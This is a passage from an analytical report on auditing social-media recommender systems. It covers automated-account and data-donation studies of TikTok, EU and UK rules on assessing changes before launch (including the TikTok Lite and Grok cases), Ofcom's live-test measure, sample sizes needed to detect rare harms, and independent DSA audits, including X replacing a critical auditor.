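Saffari and Pierri describe their figures as upper bounds on what TikTok can serve, not as estimates of what real teenagers see. Even "upper bound" may be too strong, because a real person could behave in ways that get worse results than any of the researchers' scripts.

Data donation helps fill this gap. Under EU privacy law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used such records to examine the first thousand videos in each user's history. Between 30% and 50% of those videos matched interests the user had already shown, and the rest seemed to be attempts to find new ones. Following accounts and liking videos had the strongest influence on recommendations, as an earlier audit with automated accounts had found. This agreement is some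 evidence that scripted accounts can reveal how the system treats real ones.

Donated data, by contrast, cannot show what people would have seen if they had behaved differently. The counterfactual bots combined the two approaches by giving automated accounts the histories of real people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that histories dominated by far-right videos made up only about 1% of their sample, a share that an audit using only invented far-right accounts could not have measured.

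### Terms of service, bans and cost

Platforms generally forbid automated accounts. Pecher and colleagues accept that they may have broken TikTok's terms of service, but argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks. Their reading of the law may be little help to a team outside the EU.

Platforms also look for automated accounts and remove them, because spammers and propagandists use them too. TikTok banned five of the accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues during their audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly, possibly because of faulty proxy servers, that they had to abandon the audit there. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs and could use only 323, partly because of bans and partly because phones lost their connection. They had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped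 up its detection after 11 November, which ended the study. Detection can also bias the results, since a platform might treat an account it suspects is automated differently from a real one long before banning it.

Labelling videos is now cheap, and most of the cost of these tests is labour. Saffari and Pierri paid about $50 for the AI model that labelled their sample, although it produced refusals instead of labels for about 1% of the videos, including some of the most explicit. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months replicating published work, because code was missing and TikTok kept changing its website. Solarova and colleagues want such tests to become part of the audits that the DSA requires, which would mean someone has to fund this maintenance every year.

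## Checks required before launch in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK require companies to assess certain changes for harm before launching them. The EU's requirement is a short clause in the Digital Services Act (DSA). The UK's is in the Online Safety Act 2023, and Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, has also recommended ways to test recommender systems. Under both laws, the company does the assessment itself and can launch the change without the regulator's approval.

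### The clause in Article 34

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

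The DSA defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact", so the company is the first to judge whether the clause applies. It has to estimate a change's effect on risk to decide whether a full assessment is required. A careful company would therefore need to screen every change quickly and fully assess the few that look serious.

### TikTok Lite

The first test of the clause came in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. TikTok capped the points users could earn each day and said the programme was for adults only, but the Commission doubted that its age checks worked.

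On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment that the company should have done before the launch, and gave it 24 hours. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, suspecting that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, above all the risk of addiction. It also threatened to suspend the rewards throughout the EU while it investigated, and gave TikTok two days to respond, but TikTok suspended them itself on 24 April.

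The Commission closed the case on 5 August, 105 days after opening it. TikTok committed to permanently withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments legally binding, so TikTok could be fined for breaking them. Peers calls such commitments "in effect, a settlement", because they come before any final decision.

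This ended the rewards within a week of the Commission's first request. But the Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law, so other companies did not learn what an adequate assessment would have contained. For example, it remained unclear how an assessment should treat the daily cap, which limited how much TikTok paid out but let users keep watching after they reached it. An assessment could have used test data to show whether they did.

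The TikTok case suggests that a limited launch counts as deployment. TikTok had released the app in only two of the EU's 27 member states, and the Commission still expected an assessment beforehand. By the same reasoning, a company could not delay the assessment until a staged release had reached all users. It is less clear whether an A/B test on 1% of users counts.

### Grok and the limits of self-assessment

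The European Commission used the clause again in January 2026, in its investigation of the Grok chatbot on X. By then, X users had been able to make Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X had been adding Grok's functions to its service since 2024. The Commission is examining whether X sent it an "ad hoc risk assessment report" before deploying functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks.

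Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X neither mentioned nor assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. In one of the reports, X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision.

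Vergnolle asks how much self-assessments are worth if platforms can choose which services to include. The problem is worse for checks before launch, because the duty to carry them out depends on the risks the company has already identified. A company that has rated a risk as low, or left a product out of its reports, can easily conclude that a new function needs no special assessment. The Commission can disagree, but usually only after it notices the launch.

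### Does the clause cover a change of weights?

TikTok's rewards and Grok's image editing were features that anyone could see. It is unsettled whether the clause also covers a change to ranking weights, like the one Facebook made in 2018.

A change in ranking weights is arguably not a "functionality" in the ordinary sense of the word, since giving comments more points, for example, does not let users do anything new. Companies also adjust weights constantly, as X's published settings show, so a full legal assessment of each adjustment would create a lot of paperwork and improve safety very little.

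The purpose of Article 34 supports requiring companies to assess changes to a recommender system's weights. Peers explains that platforms must assess risks that come from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithmic systems. The Commission objected to TikTok's rewards because they might keep people watching compulsively. A change of weights could have the same effect, so it would be odd if a company had to assess only the rewards.

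The Commission's own practice points weakly towards the narrower reading. In its January announcement it mentioned the ad hoc report only in connection with Grok's functions. It dealt with X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system separately, under the general duties. SCL refers to the switch as "announced", so the Commission may have thought it too early to ask whether X had deployed it without an assessment. The findings of November 2026 on TikTok's For You feed also rest on the general duty to assess risks diligently, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

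The most sensible reading is probably that a change of weights counts if its likely effect is large enough. Replacing the whole ranking model would then need an assessment, as would a change on the scale of Facebook's, but routine tuning would not. Small changes could still add up without triggering an assessment. Twenty adjustments that each raise exposure to harmful posts by 1% would together raise it by 22%, though none would be critical alone. The yearly assessment might detect the combined increase, but only after it had affected users.

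### The UK's duty to assess significant changes

The Online Safety Act has broader wording. A provider must carry out a further risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". One such duty covers illegal content, and another covers content harmful to children on services that children are likely to use. Both apply to small services as well as large ones.

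Ranking weights are part of a service's design, so in the UK the question is whether a change to them is "significant". Ofcom's guidance treats a change as more likely to be significant if it affects many users or a vulnerable group such as children, or if it weakens an existing safeguard. Under that guidance, it would be hard to argue that a big change to the ranking of teenagers' feeds is not significant.

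A provider can do this assessment without telling Ofcom about the change in advance. In March 2026, Ofcom (2026) demanded that Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube end "product testing on children". It complained that companies regularly launched AI tools that children used widely, without parents knowing whether anyone had tested the tools for safety. It expected the six services to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before deploying them.

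In May, Ofcom (2026) reported that five services had agreed to tell it whenever they updated a risk assessment ahead of a significant change. Ofcom says this goes beyond their legal duties. TikTok said it would notify Ofcom "where required", which is a much weaker promise. The arrangement should give Ofcom some chance to examine a change before children see it, a chance the Commission did not have with TikTok Lite. But it is voluntary, and a company does not have to notify Ofcom about a change it decides is not significant.

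### Ofcom's measure on live tests

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) include a measure, ICU E1, on what to record during live tests of recommender systems. Ofcom issued the codes on 24 February 2025, according to its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), and they came into force that March. The measures are not mandatory, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum*, but a provider that follows them counts as complying with the duties they relate to. A provider that takes a different approach must record what it did and how that meets the duty.

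The measure applies to a service that tests changes to its recommender system on the live platform and has a medium or high risk of at least two of these kinds of illegal harm:

- terrorism
- child sexual abuse material
- encouraging or assisting suicide
- hate
- harassment, stalking, threats and abuse
- drugs
- extreme pornography
- intimate image abuse
- foreign interference.

The measure has no minimum size. It does not cover companies that launch changes without live tests, although few large platforms would give up tests that they rely on commercially.

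During each test, the provider should count the items that it identifies as illegal after a complaint. It can also count items that break its own rules against such material, which Ofcom calls an "illegal content proxy". For each item, it should record how many times users saw it (impressions) and how many different people saw it (reach).

An example with invented numbers shows why all of these matter. Suppose users complain about one video, the provider finds it illegal, and the test has two groups of equal size.

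| | Current ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal videos identified | 1 | 1 |
| Impressions | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Reach | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Average views per person reached | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A simple count of illegal videos is the same for both versions. But the new ranking shows the video a third more often and to fewer people, so each of them sees it more times. Whether that is worse depends on the video, but the company would at least know to look into it.

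Ofcom also says that the test must run long enough for complaints to arrive, and that the provider must keep the relevant data and be able to process the complaints. The provider should then log the results for each version, describe how the versions differ and record which one it chose. Staff who work on the recommender system should have access to this log and consult it when they plan later changes. At Facebook, such a log could have helped engineers avoid unknowingly undoing their colleagues' work against clickbait.

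The measure is much vaguer about what should happen when the results are bad. The provider has to analyse them, and they should be good enough to show whether the change would raise the risk of users encountering illegal content. But Ofcom has not set a level at which the provider must drop the change, so this isn't a guardrail metric in the usual sense. A company could find that views of illegal content had risen by 30%, record this in the log and launch anyway. Ofcom could then use the log against the company in an investigation, which is probably the strongest pressure the measure exerts. The measure also sets no minimum number of users or required margin of error, so a test far too small to detect an increase in risk could still satisfy it.

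Relying on complaints is a more basic weakness, because people who want illegal material rarely report it. If a new ranking got better at sending terrorist propaganda to sympathisers and keeping it away from everyone else, complaints would fall and the change would look safer. The measure also excludes lawful content, so it would not have counted much of the political hostility that Facebook's 2018 change rewarded.

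| | EU: Article 34 clause | UK: significant-change duty | UK: live-test measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | The very largest | All sizes | Those that run live tests and have enough risk |
| Trigger | A function likely to have a critical impact | A significant change to design or operation | A live test of a change to a recommender system |
| Harms covered | Systemic risks, including some from lawful content | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Illegal content |
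| What the company must do | Assess the risk | Assess the risk | Measure, analyse and log |
| Regulator's approval needed | No | No | No |

### Children's feeds and the November 2026 amendments

UK rules on what a feed may show to children are stricter. Ofcom says services must keep pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders away from under-18s altogether. They must not push other harmful content, such as violent material or dangerous challenges, into children's feeds. A separate code for protecting children contains 50 measures, some on recommender systems.

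Ofcom's surveys suggest that these rules have had little effect so far. Ofcom found that 73% of children aged 11 to 17 had come across harmful content within four weeks. Of those, 35%, or about one in four of all those surveyed, remembered seeing it while scrolling through a feed. These figures rely on children's recollections and cover all services together. TikTok and YouTube replied that their feeds were already safe for children and did not commit to any significant changes. Ofcom said it might require an independent expert audit or use new powers to monitor the services' algorithms remotely as they run.

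On 16 November 2026 the government put a further package before Parliament. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists amendments to four codes and one new code, on technology for detecting illegal content. The minister for online safety says in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) that the package will protect children from suspected illegal content in their feeds while services assess it. A service would therefore have to reach a decision on a suspected post before its feed could recommend the post to a child.

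Mondaq's *Ofcom consults on additional online safety measures* describes a wider earlier proposal, which would have stopped services recommending potentially illegal material to users in general until someone had checked it. The statement to Parliament mentions this protection only for children. Limiting the rule to children would do less harm to lawful posts that are wrongly suspected, since they would temporarily lose only their younger audience, but services could still recommend potentially illegal material to adults before anyone had checked it.

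The amendments are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and they take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't apply before mid-January 2027. The measure on live tests seems likely to change little. Ofcom's consolidated draft of the code, published in June 2026, kept the test log requirements unchanged.

### How many users a test needs

Even a company that follows all these rules can miss a serious harm, because rare events are hard to measure. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 meets a certain harm during a test, and that a change to the ranking raises this by a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is:

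n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share of users who encounter the harm under the current ranking, and δ is the increase the test should detect. With p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.00001, n is about 16 million. The company would expect about 1,600 affected people in one group and 1,760 in the other.

The 16 follows from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. To meet both, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. The variance of the difference is about 2p(1 − p)/n, so the multiplier is 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

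The formula also assumes two equal groups, a single planned comparison and users who do not influence one another. The last assumption is false for a social network, where users influence one another, for example by resharing posts. Finally, the formula assumes that the company knows exactly which users encountered the harm. If the company recognises only half the cases, both p and δ halve, and the test needs twice as many people.

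A platform with 45 million EU users, the threshold for a very large platform, would have to put 32 million of them into this one experiment to reliably detect a rise in the harm from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 users. If it put 1% of its users, or 450,000 people, in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about two thirds. Yet even the smaller rise would expose 1,000 more people to the harm on a service with 100 million users.

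The rarer the harm, the larger the test has to be:

| Share of users who meet the harm | Users per group needed to detect a rise of a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 4,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 158,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 million |

The rate in the first row is close to the share of children in Ofcom's survey who remembered seeing harmful content in a feed. When exposure is this common, a large platform could easily detect changes in it by surveying a few thousand young users in each group. The difficulty of detecting rare harms is therefore a good excuse for missing them, but it doesn't excuse missing common ones.

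### Proxies and pooled tests

A test can be smaller if it measures a proxy, something more common that tends to come before the harm. Very few teenagers hurt themselves during an experiment, but many more might be shown long runs of videos about self-harm. If 1% were, the test would need 158,000 users per group to detect a rise to 1.1%.

A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it stands for. Complaints are a common proxy, but a company could reduce them by making the "report" button harder to find, without protecting anyone. A ranking model can also learn to favour material that falls just outside the proxy's definition. Companies therefore need to check periodically that a proxy still predicts the harm, which requires the large, slow studies the proxy was meant to replace.

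A company could also test many changes at once, using a holdout group that gets none of them. If five changes each raise a harm by 10%, together they raise it by 61%. Detecting that increase takes roughly half a million users per group instead of 16 million. The company would not learn which change was responsible, but it would know to investigate. This would also help with small adjustments that Article 34 may not cover individually.

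### Testing suspected harms on users

If the company suspects before testing a change that it is harmful, and is right, the test itself will cause n × δ extra cases of harm. For a 10% rise in a rare harm, that is about 160 people, however rare the harm is.

Testing only high-risk users would require fewer participants but would not reduce the number of extra cases. If almost all cases occurred among 1% of users, and the company could identify those users, it could run the test on 158,000 of them per group instead of 16 million people in general. There would still be about 160 extra cases, all among the people most at risk.

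Few people would object to a test that exposes users to a little more spam, but it is hard to imagine a research ethics committee approving one that exposes a child to material that encourages suicide. However, a company that launches the change without testing it exposes every user. On a service with 100 million users, that means 1,000 extra cases instead of the 160 in a test, so the ethical objection to the test applies even more strongly to an untested launch.

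Before testing on real users, a company can compare the two rankings on stored posts or run automated accounts through a private copy of the new feed. If it suspects that something already in the feed is harmful, it can test removing it. This takes as many users, but if the suspicion is correct, the test group will have about 160 fewer cases. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 made a similar choice when they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it.

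Those academics also had their participants' consent. Users in an ordinary A/B test generally don't know that they are in one, and children are poorly placed to consent. This supports Ofcom's call for an end to product testing on children, by which it meant that companies should assess the risks first. A complete ban would conflict with Ofcom's own measure on live tests, which depends on what real users encounter. If a company kept under-18s out of every live test, it would have evidence only about adults and would first see how a change affected children after the full launch.

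## Three rounds of independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Platforms write their own risk assessments, so Article 37 of the DSA also requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor examines whether the company has met its DSA duties, including those on recommender systems and systemic risks, and whether it has kept to any EU codes of conduct it has signed. Companies published 19 audit reports in 2024 and 23 in 2025, and third-round reports are now coming out.

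### The rules for auditors

The platform chooses its auditor as well as paying for the audit. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, an audit by the accounting firm BDO covering August 2024 to June 2025, quotes the conditions that Article 37 sets for an auditing firm:

- It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12.
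- It must not have audited the platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and professional ethics.

These conditions address conflicts of interest from other work for the same client, but they do less to address the firm's interest in keeping the audit contract. Although the fee cannot depend on the audit opinion, a platform that dislikes the opinion can hire another firm the following year.

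The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and must answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's delegated regulation, which adds detailed rules to Article 37, a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

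If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. The audit report goes to the Commission and the national regulator, and the platform must publish a version of it within three months. A negative opinion carries no penalty in itself. The Commission can use it as evidence, but must reach its own legal conclusion before fining a platform.

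### A standard from financial auditing

Most of the auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. The auditor gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Solarova and colleagues list the five methods auditors use under this standard. The invented examples in the table show how each method might apply to a setting that turns off personalised recommendations.

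| Method | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Reads the code behind the setting |
| Observation | Watches someone else carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer use the setting |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks the product manager what the setting does |
| Confirmation | Gets supporting evidence from a third party | Asks an outside contractor for its test results |
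| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Uses the setting and checks whether the feed changes |

Auditors could use only the first three methods and never look at a feed. Re-performance comes closest to a behavioural audit, but one successful check does not show that the setting worked all year, because the company keeps retraining and adjusting its ranking models.

### The same duties, different tests

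Two articles of the DSA deal specifically with recommender systems. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language the "main parameters" of its recommendations, including which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, commonly a chronological feed of followed accounts. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge such things as a person's interests.

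Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested the duty to let users switch, using the 2024 reports on four platforms.

| Platform and auditor | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | They were |
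| TikTok (KPMG) | Tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the audited period | Not enough evidence about all the changes to the system |

EY used two different tests for the same duty in the same year. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services differ. The YouTube test was better because EY looked at what the system recommended. But EY did not report how much the recommendations changed, so an option that replaced one video in fifty might have passed.

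KPMG, TikTok's auditor, asked the hardest question and admitted that it could not answer it. Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged such limits, while other platforms got positive ones despite similar difficulties. A worse rating may therefore reflect a more demanding auditor rather than a worse platform. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

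The auditors also used different definitions. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how platforms interpreted the requirement that the choice of feed be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to mean one click from the feed. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, took it to mean that the tools were available to all users. TikTok's definition was blacked out. The audit methods varied just as widely. Pinterest's auditor examined code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. Snap's auditor sampled recommender systems and checked whether the company had tested and approved them according to its own policies.

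Auditors often accepted the platform's interpretation of the law. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice did not last, but EY did not mention the problem. Whether Article 38 requires a lasting choice is a legal question, which an auditor cannot answer without interpreting the article.

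Auditors also differed in how they checked compliance with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Meta's auditor accepted users' stated ages. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had validated the company's method of telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure.

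In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. A positive opinion on Article 27 may therefore mean that the published description of a recommender system matches the company's internal documents, but it does not mean that the auditor found the feed safe.

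### What the opinions add up to

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the opinions in the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

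The last row barely changed because a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. BDO counted 75 duties that applied to X. A service with that many duties and an average rate of negative ratings would have received about eight negative ratings in 2024 and four or five in 2025, so its overall opinion would have been negative in both years.

KPMG sells these audits and has TikTok as a client, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement. Anyone can check its count against the published reports, but the rise in positive ratings has two caveats. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Such duties made up between 17% and 20% of the total at Facebook, Instagram and the online shop Zalando in 2025. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before.

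Ratings can be unstable from year to year. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative rating in 2024 but had the highest share of negative ratings in 2025. Its auditor rated whole articles of the law in 2025, and KPMG applied each rating to every duty within the article, which may have exaggerated the change.

Ratings seemed to improve most on the rules for recommender systems, Articles 27 and 38. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of ratings were negative, depending on the part of the articles, and in 2025 none were. But KPMG noted that many platforms still explained too little about how they weight the factors in their rankings. Article 27 is about disclosure, so a platform can improve its rating by rewriting a help page, without changing what anyone sees in the feed.

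Ratings on systemic risk were much weaker:

| 2025 ratings | Positive | With comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Considering what influences them, including recommender systems, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Even the positive ratings here mostly concern procedure. When EY audited YouTube's risk assessment in 2024, it inspected the criteria YouTube had used to score the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel found no sign that EY had made its own judgment of the risks. Auditors were similarly cautious about the duty to assess critical new functions before launch. In 2024 the auditors of at least three services, AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal rules on when to do this assessment. None of the three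 told the company that it should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

The audits for 2026 have a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, which include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, for platforms that have signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditors can also use the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, which are more specific than the law but not binding. Under the guidelines, platforms should review risks to minors every year and after significant changes, and a user's stated age is not sufficient proof.

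Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by the start of December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Most of the companies that had published now compared their protections for children with the guidelines, which should make their reports easier to compare.

The clearest negative opinion so far concerns Pornhub, which again refused to check the age of all its visitors. The company argued that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which shows that an auditor can do little when a platform disagrees.

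### X changes its auditor

FTI had also carried out X's first audit, and its report was the most critical of the 2024 round. Albert notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor that year to give negative ratings on systemic risk. X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed firms.

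FTI's findings appear in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. The two firms rated the same duties as follows:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main parameters, Article 27(1) | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Explain which criteria matter most and why, Article 27(2) | Negative | Positive |
| Offer feeds without profiling, Article 38 | Positive with comments | Positive |
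| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider what influences them, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |

On Article 27(2), FTI found that X's public explanation did not make clear which criteria mattered most or why. It suggested that X describe the main factors in the first, rougher stage of ranking as how much people had engaged with a post, how much the user had engaged with its author, and how credible the author was.

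A year later BDO made inquiries, looked at X's public documentation and found that it contained the required information. BDO's published entry on this duty does not mention FTI's criticism or explain what had changed, so a reader cannot tell whether X had improved the documentation or BDO had applied a different standard from FTI's.

FTI's criticism of the risk assessment was more serious. X scored each risk before and after its safeguards, but FTI often saw no connection between the safeguards and the lower score. For illegal sales, X listed five possible harms and five safeguards, then halved the risk score without matching any safeguard to a harm. X also treated its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which it leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread, only as a safeguard. It did not assess the risk that leaving those posts up can create.

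X could not show that its safeguards worked either. The only metric FTI identified was the amount of prohibited content that X's systems had missed and users had then reported. Like Ofcom's measure on live tests, this metric depends on people complaining. FTI also could not confirm that X had adapted its algorithms in response to any risk it had identified.

FTI's own audit had weaknesses. FTI cut back its planned tests on Articles 27 and 38 because X's experts were not available, and it got less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged. Some of its ratings were also too lenient. It found that X had completed its first risk assessment late and had therefore been "non-compliant" with Article 34(1), but still rated X's compliance with that duty "positive with comments".

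X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group whose guidance made it likely that the firm would give no opinion on the systemic-risk duties. Albert asks whether audit capture has already happened under the DSA. The law allowed X to change firms, and the sequence of events does not prove why it did. But if a company can replace a critical auditor with one that will probably give no opinion, other auditors have a reason to be cautious about criticizing their clients.

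BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because the Commission's investigations prevented it from reaching a conclusion on ten duties. It did not rate any individual duty negative. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A negative overall opinion can therefore mean either that the auditor found violations or that it could not reach a conclusion on some duties.

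### Silence during investigations

The guidance that BDO followed comes from the European Contact Group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The guidance advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating whether the platform complies with it. In 2024, EY gave no opinion on 14 duties at Facebook for this reason, and KPMG gave none on six at TikTok. Both sets included Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), the core duties on systemic risk.

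The auditors argue that they cannot be confident in their conclusions because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel finds no basis for these gaps in Article 37. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY did not lack access. Holznagel points out that the delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and that outside warnings can raise such doubts. If the opening of an investigation counts as a warning, as he believes, auditors should test more. His argument is persuasive because auditors never see all the evidence that might exist, and FTI showed that a firm can reach conclusions while an investigation is under way.

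The gaps also fall where the Commission sees the greatest need for scrutiny, so auditors are likely to report less on the platforms that worry it most. KPMG found that the Commission's formal requests for information most often concerned systemic risk, followed by recommender systems.

When an auditor gave no opinion on a duty, its audit is hard to compare with what the Commission later found. The European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA, in a case about its risk assessment of the For You feed. KPMG had given no opinion on that duty in 2024, so its audit neither detected the problem nor wrongly cleared the company. The same audit gave no opinion on Article 34(1) in the year of the TikTok Lite case. EY gave no opinion on the risk assessments of Facebook and Instagram either, so an adverse finding by the Commission is not evidence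 for or against the quality of its audit.

FTI's audit opinions on X can be compared with the Commission's later rulings on the same duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly because its public database of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to access. FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, had been too lenient on this point. In X's 2024 audit, it found that the database contained what the law required, although it warned that the search tools might be impractical.

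FTI did better on deceptive design. It found that X had no established process for detecting designs that manipulate users, and the Commission's fine also covered X's misleading verification badge. Two examples are too few to show how reliable such audits are, but they do show where an auditor went wrong. BDO reached no conclusion on either duty in 2025.

### Common definitions and behavioural tests

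Chapman proposes common definitions of the key terms and a minimum standard for data, evidence and documentation. For example, a definition of "main parameters" could require platforms to disclose the data and weights they use in ranking. Auditors could also ask for tests the company has already run on whether users find and understand the settings. This would take little extra work, because large platforms routinely test changes to their interfaces.

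The behavioural tests that Solarova and colleagues want to add would be fairly simple for Article 38. An auditor could create two groups of accounts that follow the same people, have one group watch football and the other cookery, and then switch both to the feed without profiling. If that feed ignores past viewing, a football account and a cookery account should share about as many posts as two football accounts do. If two football accounts share 60% of their posts but a football account and a cookery account share only 25% (invented figures), past viewing is probably still affecting the feed. Auditors could repeat this measurement on every platform.

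The researchers suggest, for example, testing compliance with the ban on profiling minors for advertising by using teenagers' and adults' accounts that have the same interests. The accounts would use the platform for up to an hour a day over a period of, for example, 20 days. If the teenagers' accounts do not get significantly fewer advertisements that match their interests than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

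That unhelpfully reverses the burden of proof. A test with too few accounts would rarely find a significant difference, so it could condemn a platform that obeys the law. A platform might also show an advertisement for football boots because the user is watching a football video, without using a profile. A better test would give two groups of teenagers' accounts different histories, show them the same videos and compare the advertisements. If the advertisements differ by more than chance, the platform is probably using the histories.

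Behavioural audits are hard to replicate and cannot assess a company's governance or record-keeping, so Solarova and colleagues would use them to supplement the existing audits rather than replace them. An auditor under Article 37 would have a large advantage over the academics who run such tests now, because it could ask the platform for internal data to check whether the scripted accounts behave like real users and would not have to worry about the platform banning those accounts.

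### Who should choose the auditor?

Better tests will not help much if auditors are reluctant to report bad results. Solarova and colleagues name three alternatives that have had little attention: rotating audit firms, publicly funded audit bodies, and adversarial audits.

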